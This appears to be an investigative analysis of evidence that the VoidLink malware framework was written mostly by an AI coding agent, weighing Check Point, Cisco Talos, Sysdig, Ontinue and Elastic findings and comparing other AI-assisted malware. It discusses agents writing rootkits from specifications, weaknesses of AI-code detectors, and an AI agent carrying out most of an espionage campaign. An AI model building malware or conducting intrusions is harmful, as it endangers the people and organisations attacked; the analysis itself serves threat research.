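A better comparison is between the schedules and the state of the project on 13 January, when Check Point judged most of the components to be close to completion. Work that started on 27 November and kept to the plan would have ended in mid-April 2026 on the 20-week schedule and in late June on the 30-week one. The developer had most of a framework within 47 days, which is about three times as fast as the shorter schedule and four and a half times as fast as the longer one, assuming the plans covered roughly what Check Point saw. Comparing the 30-week schedule with a single week would exaggerate the speedup to 30 times.

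These ratios measure only how much sooner the work was done. If one person did the work of three teams, the saving in labour was larger, but it is hard to say by how much.

### The "50 hours a week" comparison

TechRadar's headline compared VoidLink to the work of three development teams "working 50 hours a week." The 50-hour figure does not appear in the article itself or in the text of Check Point's January report or March digest, and neither Rath nor Drimel Neto used it in their interview. The headline writer may have found it in a screenshot of the plan or in material Check Point sent to journalists, but the number has not been traced to either, so it should not be attributed to Check Point.

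The headline also leaves out the size of the teams. If each of the three teams had one person working 50 hours a week for 30 weeks, the total would be 3 × 30 × 50, or 4,500 hours. The table shows how much the total depends on these assumptions.

| People in each team | Hours over 20 weeks | Hours over 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 22,500 |

With a 40-hour week, the totals for one-person teams fall to 2,400 and 3,600 hours. The highest total in the table is more than nine times the 2,400-hour figure. Most of that difference comes from team size, which Check Point does not report. The teams had no known members, so there may be no correct size to use.

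A week has 168 hours, and 4,500 hours is about 27 times that. This ratio doesn't measure how much more productive AI made the developer, because it compares hours of human labour with hours on the clock. An agent can keep working while its user sleeps, so the developer may have spent 80 hours at the computer that week, or 20.

If the developer also worked 50 hours a week from 27 November until Check Point published its first report on 13 January, the total would be about 340 hours. The planned work of three one-person teams would have taken roughly 9 to 13 times as long as that. This at least compares labour with labour, but it relies on an AI's guess about the schedule, a working week taken from a headline and an invented figure for the developer's hours. It only illustrates what the claims would mean if they were true.

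### What 88,000 lines of code can show

The 88,000-line figure is better sourced than the 50-hour figure because it appears in one of the recovered files. It works out to about 12,600 lines a day over seven days, or about 14,700 a day over Rath's six days.

At that rate, the developer could not have read the code carefully as it appeared. Reading all of it in seven ten-hour days would have meant finishing a line about every three seconds, with no time left to test the program or correct the plan. The developer must have skimmed most of the code or left it unread, unless much of it already existed.

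The line count is a poor measure of how much the program can do. Suppose two programmers each write the late-fee calculation for the bicycle shop's program. One finds a general rule and writes it in five lines. The other writes a separate ten-line rule for each of the shop's 12 kinds of bicycle, 120 lines in all. Customers pay the same fees either way, but by line count, the second programmer produced 24 times as much. The longer version also takes more work to change when the shop raises its prices.

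VoidLink contains some code of this repetitive kind. According to The Hacker News (2026), Sysdig's evidence included debug messages in an identical format across all the modules and response templates that covered every possible field. Sysdig thought it most likely that AI had produced this routine material while a skilled developer provided the architecture and security knowledge. Check Point's list of modules also contains near-duplicates, such as two port scanners (tools that check which network services a computer offers) with identical descriptions.

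Check Point Research does not explain what the count includes. Programmers sometimes leave out blank lines, comments, tests and code borrowed from other projects, and these can make up a large share of the total. The number comes from a report in VoidLink's files, and the agent may well have written that report. The researchers had the source code and could have counted the lines, but they do not mention doing so. The March digest nevertheless calls the total "functional code," though a line count cannot show whether code is functional.

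Check Point also does not say how much code the developer started with, so the agent's daily output is uncertain. If 20,000 of the 88,000 lines already existed, the agent added about 9,700 a day. If the agent rewrote everything, as Check Point believes, all the lines were new, but the old code may still have left it with fewer decisions to make.

Even if half of the lines were old, borrowed or blank, the rest would still come to about 6,300 a day, far more than one person could write by hand. The line count is therefore reasonable evidence that the developer had a lot of help from AI or from other people, but much weaker evidence for any particular gain in productivity.

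Some of the speed may also have come from following existing designs, because a complicated program takes less time to build when other programmers have already worked out what its parts should be. Since 2022, Cisco Talos has tracked attack frameworks that operators can set up quickly, and it considers VoidLink a large step in a predictable direction. Check Point thought Cobalt Strike probably inspired the system for add-on modules. Rath found no new technique in the program.

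### Cisco Talos and the earlier victims

The most serious challenge to the one-week account comes from Cisco Talos. Talos calls VoidLink's users UAT-9921, but this is a label for a set of related activity, so it does not identify an organisation or show how many people were involved.

Talos believes with medium confidence that UAT-9921 has been active since at least 2019, though not necessarily with VoidLink. It concludes that the group knows Chinese, based on the framework's language, the code comments and the planning documents. According to Talos, the group enters servers with login details it already has or through flaws in their software, then installs VoidLink and uses the compromised machines to look for others. Most known victims are technology companies, but the group scans whole blocks of network addresses, so Talos doubts that it chose particular targets.

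The group does not seem to use AI in its attacks. Talos thinks AI was used only to develop VoidLink, which is consistent with Check Point's account.

The disagreement is about timing, since the first victims date from two to three months before the earliest plan. Talos does not think these dates necessarily conflict, because it assigns the victims to version 1.0 and the plans to version 2.0. But it does not give the number of victims or explain how it identified the version.

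The version numbers are confusing. The sample Rath found in December identified itself as 3.0, and nearly all the modules Check Point listed in January also had a "v3" label. Talos may be using a different numbering system from the developer's. The agent may also have put the same number on everything even though there weren't two earlier versions. Sysdig counted the uniform labels among its signs of AI, and parts of a program people have developed over several years do tend to have different version numbers.

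If Talos is right about version 1.0, the concept for VoidLink was at least two months old by the week of 27 November to 4 December, and somebody had already tried the malware on real machines. That week would then have been the time needed for a new version, not the time in which one person took VoidLink "from concept to a working, evolving reality," as Check Point had described it.

Experience with an earlier version could have saved time even if none of its code survived. Suppose the guesthouse owner has run a booking website for a summer and now wants a better one. The owner knows which pages guests use, what they keep asking and that two of them once booked the same room. A specification based on that experience will be more complete than one written before the first guest arrived, and an agent that follows it should make fewer mistakes. VoidLink's developer may have learned similar things,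 either by using an earlier version or from the people who carried out the attacks.

There are other ways to read the report. Talos calls the victims "VoidLink-related," which could include companies that UAT-9921 entered with other tools before it installed VoidLink. The September malware might also have been a simpler program with some of the same parts. Comparing a September sample with the December code would show how much the developer carried over, but neither company's report does this.

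Talos gives a figure that seems to conflict with Check Point's. It refers to a "reported development timeline of around two months" and says a small team would have struggled to meet it without an AI-based programming environment. Talos does not say which dates this covers. Check Point published its second report almost eight weeks after the date on the earliest plan, so Talos was probably counting the whole known period of development rather than the time to the first working implant. If so, both figures can be right.

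The two-month figure does not establish what happened before November. It also adds little independent evidence of how quickly the work was done, because Talos appears to have taken the timeline from Check Point.

### Did anyone attack with VoidLink?

In its first report, Check Point Research wrote that it had seen no evidence of real-world infections. About a week later, the company wrote in a short article that VoidLink "was not deployed against victims or used in active attacks," but offered no new evidence for this stronger statement. In his interview with Cybersecurity Today, Rath left open whether there had been a victim.

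The original wording is compatible with what Talos found. A security company mainly sees its own customers' networks and what others share, so Check Point could easily have missed attacks that Talos noticed. The later wording is compatible only if it refers to the version in the exposed plans and all of the victims had an older one. Check Point did not make that distinction, and it did not mention Talos's victims in its March digest.

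Talos has the better evidence on whether VoidLink was used against real targets, because it reports seeing victims, while Check Point reports only that it saw none. The rootkit files that Elastic Security Labs obtained also contained signs of use against real targets. VoidLink, or an early form of it, had probably reached other people's computers before Check Point reported seeing no victims.

That does not prove that anyone committed a crime. Talos could not rule out red teaming, partly because VoidLink has oversight features. A security firm testing several clients could leave traces in different industries over several months. The victims could say whether they had agreed to a test, but Talos does not name them.

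Talos's description of VoidLink as a "near-production-ready proof of concept" is also a little hard to reconcile with months of attacks, since the phrase normally means software that isn't finished enough for regular use. Most likely, Talos was describing the newer version and the group had been using a rougher one.

### Was there only one developer?

Check Point's position on the number of developers changed several times in eleven weeks. Its researchers wrote about "developers" in the plural on 13 January, but on 20 January they wrote that an AI had "likely" built VoidLink under one person's direction. Eli Smadja of Check Point referred to "what appears to be a single actor" in a statement to The Hacker News. A few days later, Rath was nearly certain that there was one developer, and Drimel Neto called it very likely.

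By 29 March, Check Point Research no longer expressed doubt. It wrote in its digest that the exposed materials "revealed that VoidLink was authored by a single developer." The digest describes the same files as the January report and gives no new reason for certainty. Check Point may have learned more since January, but if so, it did not publish it.

Others had dropped the qualification sooner. In its account of the January report, TechRadar described VoidLink as the creation of a single developer. Elastic Security Labs did the same in its March summary of Check Point's findings, although it wrote of "developers" when discussing the rootkit code. The claim now appears in many places, but these accounts all depend on Check Point's interpretation of one set of files.

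The files suggest that one person built VoidLink, mainly because Check Point reports no trace of a colleague in them. Talos, however, wrote in February that the development of VoidLink "seems to be split into teams," three weeks after Check Point had explained that the teams came from an AI-written plan. Talos does not say whether it had seen other signs of teams. It may have assumed the teams in the plan were real, as Rath did at first.

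Talos makes the stronger point that VoidLink's operators had the source code of some of its modules, including the rootkits, and tools that could communicate with an implant without going through the control server. A customer who buys a finished program usually receives neither. This suggests that the developer belonged to UAT-9921 or worked closely with it, though Talos says it is unclear how far development and operation were separated. The operators might instead have downloaded the source code from the developer's open directory, as Check Point did, but the directory was open only briefly, and such a download would not explain how they had VoidLink by September.

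One person could therefore have directed the AI agent as part of a larger operation. Other people might have paid for the work, decided what VoidLink should do, tested it on real machines and reported what failed. Check Point's evidence comes from a server that held the development files, and it would contain little about colleagues who never edited them. Any estimate of the labour on VoidLink, including the 340 hours in the example above, would also leave out their work.

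## What happened when Check Point repeated the process?

Check Point gave an AI agent the specifications from the developer's server, and the agent wrote code resembling VoidLink's. Check Point Research described this test on 20 January and also compared VoidLink's source code with its written coding rules. The comparison links the code to the documents. The test shows that an agent could have written such code from those documents, but other evidence is needed to show that one did.

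### The match between the rules and the code

Check Point Research found that the source code matched the rules so closely that it "leaves little room for doubt" that the code was "written to those exact instructions." Check Point did not say that the match proved an AI wrote the code, and programmers who carefully followed the same rules could also have produced a match.

Cybersecurity Help's *VoidLink malware likely built by a single developer using AI* applied the phrase about doubt to the test, which made the test sound far more conclusive than Check Point had claimed. The Hacker News reported the two findings separately and applied the phrase to the coding rules.

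The more unusual the rules were, the more the match proves. If the bicycle shop's coding rules ask for function names that are easy to understand, most good code would comply, even if its author had never seen the rules. But the rules might also require every file to begin with the shop's phone number, the date and a one-line summary, in that order. Code that does this throughout almost certainly came from someone who had read the rules, or from a model that had them.

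The file headers that Check Point published side by side are closer to the second kind of rule, so they are good evidence of a link. But one picture cannot show how often the code broke the rules, and Check Point does not say how many files it compared or whether it found exceptions.

The match is a little harder to interpret because the developer gave the agent some old code. If the model based its rules on conventions in that code, the code would have followed the rules from the start, and a close match would not show that the agent had rewritten it. Check Point thinks there was little old code. If so, the old code could explain only a small part of the match.

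It is also unclear whether people would have followed the rules less closely. Programmers can use software to enforce rules about layout, but they tend to forget rules that no tool checks. An agent that reads the rules before each task may be more consistent. A nearly perfect match on the unchecked rules would be slight evidence that an agent wrote the code, but Check Point does not report results separately for the two kinds of rule.

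### What the test held fixed

Check Point Research ran the test in the ordinary TRAE environment instead of SOLO, the paid agent. It considered this sufficient because the design documents already existed. The agent followed the recovered plan's sprints, and its code resembled VoidLink's "in structure and content." The evidence that the developer used TRAE comes from the helper files, not from this test, since Check Point thought other agent software would have worked as well.

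The finished documents already specified which features the agent should build, how it should write the code and what each feature had to do to count as complete. The test left out the design stage, in which the developer and the agent had turned a text file and some old code into a detailed plan, even though Check Point Research headed its account "Generating VoidLink from Scratch."

Suppose the bicycle shop's owner gives the finished plan for the rental program to a second agent, which builds something similar. The owner learns that the plan was clear enough to build from, but not whether the second agent could have written the plan or how much of the plan's quality came from the owner's corrections.

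This limits what the test can show about the skill the developer needed. Rath told Cybersecurity Today that someone working this way no longer has to write the code by hand, but still has to understand Linux, malware and the design of large systems to write good specifications. The host, Jim Love, objected that a friend of his had simply used ChatGPT to write the specifications for a fairly sophisticated Linux program. Rath agreed that a language model had helped write VoidLink's specifications too, but argued that a person still had to know which features to ask for. The test cannot settle their disagreement because the features were already in the documents.

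The people running the test were also experts. Check Point does not report how much of the testing its researchers did themselves, or how often they had to correct the agent. A beginner with the same documents might have got a worse result or been unable to tell that it was bad.

### What Check Point did not publish

Check Point describes the test in only a few paragraphs, with some screenshots. It omits most of the details an outsider would need to judge the result.

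| Detail | What Check Point reported | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Not named | The developer may not have had an equally good one in November |
| Number of runs | Not given | One success could be typical or lucky |
| Time taken | No figure | The test cannot confirm that a week was enough |
| Amount built | Captions name only sprints 1 and 2 | Early sprints may have been easier than later ones |
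| Similarity | A general description, with no measure | "Resembled" could mean nearly identical or broadly alike |
| Complete working program | Not reported | Code can look right and still fail when its parts run together |

The report says that the model "slowly began" to produce similar code and, in the next paragraph, that it "quickly implemented" what the researchers had asked for. Both could be true of different parts of the test. Check Point then says that this way of working results in the rapid development it had observed on the developer's server. That may be right, but the report doesn't say how long the test took, so the claim about speed still rests on the dates in the developer's files and the new versions that Rath downloaded.

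Check Point Research acknowledges that the choice of model affects the quality and style of the code. Rath and his colleagues did not know which model the developer had used, so they could not deliberately choose the same one. Their test may therefore overstate what the developer's agent could do if they used a better model, or understate it if they used a worse one.

Check Point also says that such detailed documents make the result comparatively reproducible, because the model has less to interpret and strict criteria to meet. This is plausible, but a single run can only show that a result is possible. Showing how reliably it happens would take results from several runs, preferably with more than one model, and Check Point reports none.

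Check Point also does not say which versions of the documents it used. The server held the original plans, bug reports, summaries of repairs and analyses of the architecture, and some of these must have been written after the code they discuss. If the agent received them, or specifications that the developer had updated along the way, it had partial descriptions of the finished program and would be expected to produce something similar. Check Point mentions coding guidelines, feature lists and acceptance criteria, which suggests that it mainly used the plans.

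Check Point had good reason not to publish the documents or the resulting code, because they would have helped other people build malware. Reporting the number of runs or hours would have revealed much less and made the result easier to assess.

### Could people have written the same code?

The less room the documents left for interpretation, the less the test shows about who wrote the original program. If they left little, as Check Point says, a team of people working from them would produce a program similar to an agent's, just as a second agent would. The documents probably determined much of the program's structure, including how it was divided into parts.

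As an invented example, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that an agent or a team of people wrote VoidLink from the documents. Suppose also that the test had a 90 percent chance of producing similar code if an agent wrote the original, and an 80 percent chance if people did. After a successful test, the odds would be 90 to 80 in favour of the agent, a probability of about 53 percent. The probability barely changes because the test was almost as likely to succeed if people wrote the original.

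Resemblance in details that the documents did not specify would be more informative. For example, both versions of the bicycle shop's program might contain the same unnecessary postcode check that the plan never mentioned. Two programs by the same model might well share such a quirk, while a human programmer would be less likely to add it. Check Point does not report any such resemblance.

Check Point's first assessment of VoidLink is another reason for caution, because it attributed the program to expert human developers. The summary of Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July 2026, says that AI's role in making malware is "often invisible in the finished artifact," and gives VoidLink as its example. If experts could mistake VoidLink for human work, code that resembles it is not distinctively machine-made. The comparison is imperfect, since the first assessment relied heavily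 on compiled programs, whereas the test compared source code, which preserves more traces of its author.

The test was still worth doing because earlier AI-written malware was so simple that, in January, it was reasonable to doubt that an agent could build anything like VoidLink. A failure, especially in the first sprint, would have counted against Check Point's account. The agent's success removed that doubt for at least the early part of the work.

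Check Point does not seem to have relied on the test much afterwards. In their Cybersecurity Today interview, Rath and Drimel Neto based their case on the documents and timestamps and did not mention the test. Check Point Research's March digest repeats the finding about the coding rules but also leaves out the test.

### What the helper files and timestamps add

TRAE's helper files show that the developer used an AI agent on this project. TRAE created them automatically, so this conclusion does not depend on judging whether text looks machine-written. But the surviving instructions concern the design, so on their own they would also fit a developer who planned VoidLink with an agent and then gave the plan to human programmers.

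The timestamps make that explanation difficult. Producing VoidLink's 88,000 lines in the week between the earliest plan and the test report would have taken about 25 programmers, even if each wrote 500 finished lines a day, which would be very fast. They would also have had to follow the new coding rules closely from the start and leave no trace in the progress and bug reports that Check Point describes. An agent, which the developer already had open, is a much simpler explanation.

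The test shows that an agent could do this kind of work, but the case is much stronger when combined with the other evidence. The helper files show that an agent was used in the project, the code matches the plan, and the dates leave too little time for people to have written most of the code by hand. Together, this evidence makes it very likely that an agent wrote most of the code in the exposed version.

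However, nearly all of this evidence comes from one server, and a mistake about the dates would weaken several parts of the argument at once. Elastic Security Labs provides separate support. In its own collection of VoidLink's rootkit code, it found comments that look like a model's notes on successive attempted solutions, which the coding rules would not explain.

The main remaining alternative is that people had already written much of the program, perhaps as the version 1.0 that Cisco Talos linked to the September victims. The test could not detect this, because the documents that Check Point gave its agent might already have contained lessons from that version.

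The evidence also doesn't settle who designed VoidLink. Check Point's findings support only part of Sysdig's view that a skilled designer left routine code to AI, although The Hacker News wrote that they supported it. The dates and the volume of code suggest that the agent wrote far more than the routine parts. Sysdig could still be right that a skilled person designed the architecture, since Check Point's test began after that work was finished.

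## What did other laboratories find in the code?

Sysdig, Ontinue and Elastic Security Labs all found signs in VoidLink's code that AI had helped write it. They found these signs without relying on the exposed plans, so their work is a partial check on Check Point's account. The three laboratories disagree about how much a person contributed and how much that person needed to know.

| Company | Published in 2026 | Material | Conclusion about authorship |
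|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 16 January | Five compiled samples | Probably a skilled developer who used AI to work faster |
| Ontinue | 9 February | One compiled implant | Probably an AI agent, with little human review |
| Elastic Security Labs | 26 March | Source code, compiled files and scripts for the rootkits | A person and a model, through repeated testing and repair |

The three companies' material partly overlapped. Ontinue and Sysdig list the same digital fingerprint for one file, so Ontinue's implant was among Sysdig's five samples. Sysdig also found some rootkit source code in its samples, and one Chinese comment it quotes also appears in Elastic's collection. Only Sysdig published before Check Point reported on the exposed files. Ontinue and Elastic looked for signs of AI when it was already public that AI had been used, and knowing this makes it easier to see such signs in ordinary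 code.

### Sysdig's estimate

Sysdig put the probability of AI assistance at 70 to 80 percent. It does not explain how it arrived at the figure, which is probably an expert's judgement rather than a calculation. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the code AI wrote, since a developer who had a model write only the error messages would still have had AI assistance.

Sysdig noticed the identical message formats, full response templates and uniform version labels, as well as the name "John Doe" in some made-up data. English speakers use this name for an unknown or imaginary person, and it is common in the programming examples that language models learn from. A Chinese-speaking developer might be less likely to think of it, but could have copied it from a tutorial.

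The uniform formatting counts as a sign of AI because people's habits usually drift over a long project. But a programmer can also make the messages uniform by writing one function that formats them all, and VoidLink's coding standards could have had the same effect.

Sysdig saw signs of human expertise in the deep knowledge of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the choice of Zig, and practical features that suggested experience of simulated attacks. It also cited the comments, which were in natural, technically precise Chinese. It thought a native speaker had written them because they did not read like machine translation.

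These signs are weaker evidence than they would have been a few years earlier. A language model can write fluent Chinese directly, and AI probably wrote VoidLink's plans, which were in Chinese. Models also learn from a great deal of public writing about the kernel and earlier malware. The developer may have asked for Zig and the practical features, or the model may have suggested them.

Sysdig was right that AI helped build VoidLink, and The Hacker News credits it with pointing this out first. Sysdig's view that the developer was skilled is harder to confirm, because it rests mostly on the quality of the work, which a good model could also have produced.

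### Ontinue's phase labels

The implant that Downing examined for Ontinue contains messages that describe its start-up in numbered phases. The numbers go up to 8, but there is no phase 7, and two functions are both called phase 5. Downing thinks a model wrote the code in response to separate prompts, with nothing to keep the numbering consistent between them. Unlike comments, these messages can remain in the compiled program because it needs the text to display it.

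Human programmers also misnumber steps. Suppose the bicycle shop's program displays a numbered message for each step as it starts. Removing step 3 without renumbering the rest leaves a gap, and two programmers working separately can create a duplicate if each adds a step 6. The faulty numbering in VoidLink therefore suggests that the start-up code changed in several stages and that nobody checked the result carefully, but it is weaker evidence that AI wrote the code.

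Downing's other main sign was verbose logging. A log is a running record of what a program is doing, which helps programmers find faults. Evidence from ordinary software suggests that verbose logging is a weak clue to who wrote the code. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared thousands of code changes by agents and people in popular open-source projects. Agents changed the logging less often than people did in 58.4 percent of the projects. Where both added log messages, agents added about 30 percent more per 1,000 lines of code. The study covered Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, so the difference could be larger or smaller in Zig.

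The same study gives some support to Downing's view that the developer did little checking. It found that people made 72.5 percent of the later repairs to logging in code that agents had written. If agents seldom tidy their own logs, a program full of leftover messages may not have been cleaned up by a person.

Downing also argues that professional malware developers remove such messages from a finished product. That point applies only if the implant was finished. Check Point Research had described its December samples as in-progress builds, and a developer who is still testing has good reason to keep detailed logs. However, Sysdig lists a different file as the debug version, so the file Ontinue examined may have been meant for use.

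Ontinue's weakest evidence is the long rows of equals signs that separate parts of the program's text. Language models produce these, but programmers used them as dividers long before such models existed.

### Elastic's rootkit files

Elastic Security Labs had the best material for studying authorship because it had source code, including the comments and unsuccessful versions. It found at least four generations of the rootkit, which the developers had adapted to different versions of Linux. It counted ten successive attempts at one component and six at another.

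The file for the earliest generation begins with a list of changes in five phases, covering security faults, concealment, compatibility, stability and defences. Each fix is numbered by phase. Elastic compares the phases to turns in a conversation where a user asks for one kind of improvement at a time and the model numbers its changes. This is plausible, but Elastic did not recover any such conversation, and a programmer working through a list of repairs might number them the same way.

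Many of the comments explain things that an experienced kernel programmer would already know. The equivalent in the bicycle shop's program would be a comment saying "add the late fee to the bill" above the line that does so. Models often write comments like this, but so do students and tutorial writers.

Agents also differ in how many comments they write. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared code from five agents with code written by people. The median change by Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor included some comments, while the median change by Codex, Devin or a person had none. Plentiful comments are therefore some evidence of AI, but a lack of them would not have pointed to a human author. The study did not include TRAE.

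Elastic also found the same decorative dividers in every source file, including files for different versions of Linux. It concluded that one model had probably "generated or heavily modified" all of them. If the model only modified the files, someone could have written the original code by hand and later asked the model to repair and tidy it. Many of the ideas in the code would then have come from that person, even though the model added the dividers and comments.

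The notes on failed approaches are stronger evidence that a model wrote the code. They list one idea after another in the middle of the code, much as a model does when it reasons through a problem. People who are stuck leave notes like these too, but they have less reason to write them out so fully.

Elastic thought a person had decided what the rootkit should do and tried it on real systems, while a model wrote the code and corrected it when the person reported errors. It based this on files compiled for particular versions of Linux, a script that connected the rootkit to other tools, and the ten attempts, which it took as a sign of real testing.

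But a coding agent can also test and repair its own work. *SWE-chat*, a study of how people use coding agents in practice, found that only 59.4 percent of agent-written code ended up in the versions that users saved. Users discarded much of the rest, and agents rewrote some of it. Ten versions of a component are therefore fairly normal in work with an agent, and they do not show whether a person or the agent found the faults. Rath said the developer worked on a MacBook, so a person probably had to provide the Linux machines for testing, but the agent could then have run many of the tests.

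### An address that was not a victim's

Elastic's strongest claim about human involvement was that the rootkit had been used against real targets. As evidence, it cited two network addresses in the usage examples for a control script. However, Sysdig and Ontinue both identify one of these addresses as VoidLink's control server, and Elastic itself lists both as the operator's in its technical indicators.

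A programmer writing a usage example might well put in the address of a server they already have, and an agent could have copied the address from another file in the project. The addresses therefore don't show that anyone used the rootkit against a victim, and the compiled files show only that somebody prepared it for particular versions of Linux. This leaves the victims Cisco Talos reported as the main evidence of real attacks.

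The shared address does strengthen Elastic's attribution of its files to VoidLink's developer. Elastic had based that attribution partly on the files' Chinese comments and references to servers at Alibaba, a very large cloud provider, but many unrelated projects would have both. The address of VoidLink's own control server is much stronger evidence.

### How far the signs add up

AI-generated and human-written code are often hard to tell apart. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code that programmers had labelled as AI-generated with similar human code from the same projects. On more than 50 measures, the differences were much smaller than earlier laboratory studies had found. The researchers suggest that programmers use AI more carefully in real projects than those studies assumed.

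Automatic detectors of AI-written code have trouble for a related reason. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a detector on short programs in C++, Python and Java. It scored 0.996 out of a perfect 1 on similar programs, but 0.789 on a test that included unfamiliar languages and kinds of software. VoidLink's implant is written in Zig, so it would be unfamiliar to this detector. In *AICD Bench* (2026), a larger test, detectors did especially badly on code that combined human and AI work, which may well describe VoidLink.

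Several weak signs can make a strong case if they have separate causes. Suppose someone initially thinks AI and human authorship are equally likely, then finds four signs that are each twice as common in AI-written code. If the signs are independent, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1, in favour of AI, a probability of about 94 percent. But if all four result from a single style guide, they count as only one sign, and the odds are 2 to 1, or about 67 percent.

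The signs in VoidLink's code fall somewhere between these extremes. The coding standards could explain much of the uniform formatting, but not the notes on failed approaches, the missing phase number or "John Doe". These signs make AI assistance likely even without the exposed plans. They do not show that AI wrote almost everything, and the TRAE files and the dates are still much better evidence for that claim.

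### One plan or many attempts?

Check Point Research describes an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out. Elastic describes a person and a model that tried something, found that it failed and tried again. These accounts can be reconciled, because a plan can state what a component must do without ensuring that the first version works. A single sprint could include ten attempts at a difficult component. Check Point's account also allows for testing by the developer.

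The difference may come partly from what each company recovered. Check Point had the schedules and the resulting code, so the orderly side of the project was easy to see. Elastic had many discarded versions but no schedules, so it saw more of the mistakes.

The rootkits may also have needed more repair than the rest of VoidLink. An error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program. The kernel also changes from one version of Linux to the next, so the developers had to keep adapting the code. The web dashboard would probably have been much easier for an agent to write. Check Point's account could therefore be right about most of the framework, and Elastic's about the rootkits, which were among the hardest parts.

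The two companies may also have been looking at different stages of development. Elastic does not date the rootkit files, and some may belong to the version 1.0 that Talos linked to the September attacks. If so, the developer might have started with loose prompting and turned to detailed plans later. At least some of the code existed by 16 January, when Sysdig published the comment that also appears in Elastic's files. Dates for the four generations and a comparison with the source code that Check Point recovered would help to settle the order.

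The person Elastic describes may not be the developer Check Point describes. Elastic's collection included rootkit source code and a script for sending commands directly to the rootkit, much like the material Cisco Talos linked to VoidLink's operators. It could have come from an operator adapting the code with a model's help. Elastic attributes its material to the same threat actor, a term that can refer to more than one person.

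The faulty phase numbers that Ontinue found fit Elastic's account slightly better, since an agent that followed one complete plan should have had less trouble numbering the phases up to eight. But the plan may not have specified the start-up messages, and an agent could have written them over several sprints.

### How much did the developer have to know?

Elastic Security Labs concluded that writing a rootkit used to take years of kernel programming experience, but that people with moderate knowledge of Linux can now do it with an AI assistant. Ontinue also thinks it now takes less skill. Sysdig and Check Point Research instead stress the developer's expertise, which Check Point calls "deep security knowledge."

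Sysdig and Check Point are describing whoever made VoidLink, while Elastic is mainly describing what others could do with the same method. VoidLink's developer could have been an expert even if the work did not require expertise.

Elastic's claim covers only an operator who "understands the concepts" of a rootkit but could not write one from scratch. That is close to Rath's view, and all of them seem to agree that somebody had to know what to ask for. They still disagree about whether that person also had to be a good kernel programmer.

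The code is a poor guide to the developer's skill, because a sound design could have come from either the developer or the model. A model may write beginner-level comments even for an expert, so the comments do not show that the developer was a beginner. The leftover log messages and the server the developer left open suggest carelessness, but skilled people can be careless too.

Even the ten attempts at one component don't clearly show how much the developer knew. They suggest that neither the developer nor the model knew at the start what would work, but an expert might also need several attempts at a hard problem. Elastic considered the eventual solution creative and rarely documented. The developer probably knew the kernel well if they thought of it themselves, but may only have needed to recognise that it worked if the model proposed it. It is hard to tell which happened without the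 full conversation between the two.

VoidLink is consistent with Elastic's broader claim, but a single case with an unidentified developer cannot show how far the skill requirement has fallen. Measuring that would require testing people whose skills are known. Researchers could give beginners, ordinary Linux administrators and kernel specialists the same agent and the same harmless kernel programming task, then compare how many in each group succeeded. None of the three companies reports such a test.

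## How does VoidLink compare with other malware made with AI?

VoidLink was probably the first publicly documented advanced malware written mostly by AI. Criminals had written malware with AI before, but it was much simpler. In several other well-known cases, attackers used AI for other tasks, such as sorting stolen data or carrying out the attack itself.

On 20 January 2026, Check Point Research called VoidLink the "first evidently documented case" of a truly advanced framework written almost entirely by AI. Check Point was more cautious in a short article for a general audience, calling VoidLink "one of the first known examples." In March, Check Point Research added that the malware was "deployment-ready." This is the weakest part of Check Point's claim, because one feature was still unfinished in January and the researchers had judged that one of the modules would not work.

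### Three uses of AI

AI can write malware, run as part of it, or carry out an attack. If the owner of the bicycle shop has an agent write the rental program, the finished program runs without any AI. If the owner then adds a function that asks a language model which customer complaints are most urgent, the program needs a model whenever it sorts complaints. That would be true even if a person had written all of its code. The owner could also let an agent run the shop for a day, using ordinary programs that anyone can buy.

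VoidLink is an example of malware written by AI. Nobody has reported a language model inside it, and Check Point Research said it was "not a fully AI-orchestrated attack." If the developer had lost access to AI, new versions would have come more slowly, but the finished copies would have kept working. VOLTA, a program that steals data and uses a language model to rank it, could still steal data without the model but could not rank it. A spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 would largely have stopped without AI, because an AI agent was doing most of the work.

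These uses can overlap, since an agent may write code while it carries out an attack. The table lists the main cases in the order researchers reported them.

| Case | Reported | What AI did | Quality of the result | Evidence of AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 10 January 2025 | Probably helped write it | Worked, but repeated itself | Comments in the code, the group's own statements |
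| Espionage campaign | November 2025 | Carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work | A handful of successful intrusions, some invented findings | Anthropic's records of how the attackers used its agent |
| VoidLink | 20 January 2026 | Wrote almost all of the code | Advanced, but not quite finished | Plans, TRAE's helper files, source code |
| Script from a June 2026 intrusion | 8 July 2026 | Wrote the script | Worked, but messy | The script's title, structure and leftover example text |
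| Armored Likho's loaders | July 2026 | Probably wrote the programs that install the main malware | A simple first stage for more capable malware | Comments and emojis in the code |
| VOLTA | 31 October 2026 | Ranks stolen data by value | Mature malware, perhaps sold as a kit | Instructions to the model inside the program |

### Simpler malware written with AI

Check Point chose FunkSec as a contrast to VoidLink. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) describes a group that made ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The group claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware group that month. But some of the stolen data it published came from older leaks, so the true number may have been much lower.

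The researchers thought an inexperienced programmer in Algeria had written FunkSec's ransomware with help from AI. The comments in the group's scripts were in perfect English, although its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The group also linked its ransomware to AI. One person who promoted FunkSec asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data.

FunkSec's programmer also worked quickly, and many new versions appeared only days apart. But the program was clumsy. It called its main file-locking function from five places, where ordinary ransomware would need only one. Even so, only three antivirus programs detected a recent version when someone uploaded it to VirusTotal.

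The script in the table is a smaller example. *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, by the security company Huntress, describes an intrusion on 3 June 2026 in which an attacker ran the script to list the users and computers on an organisation's network. Huntress published its findings on 8 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack*.

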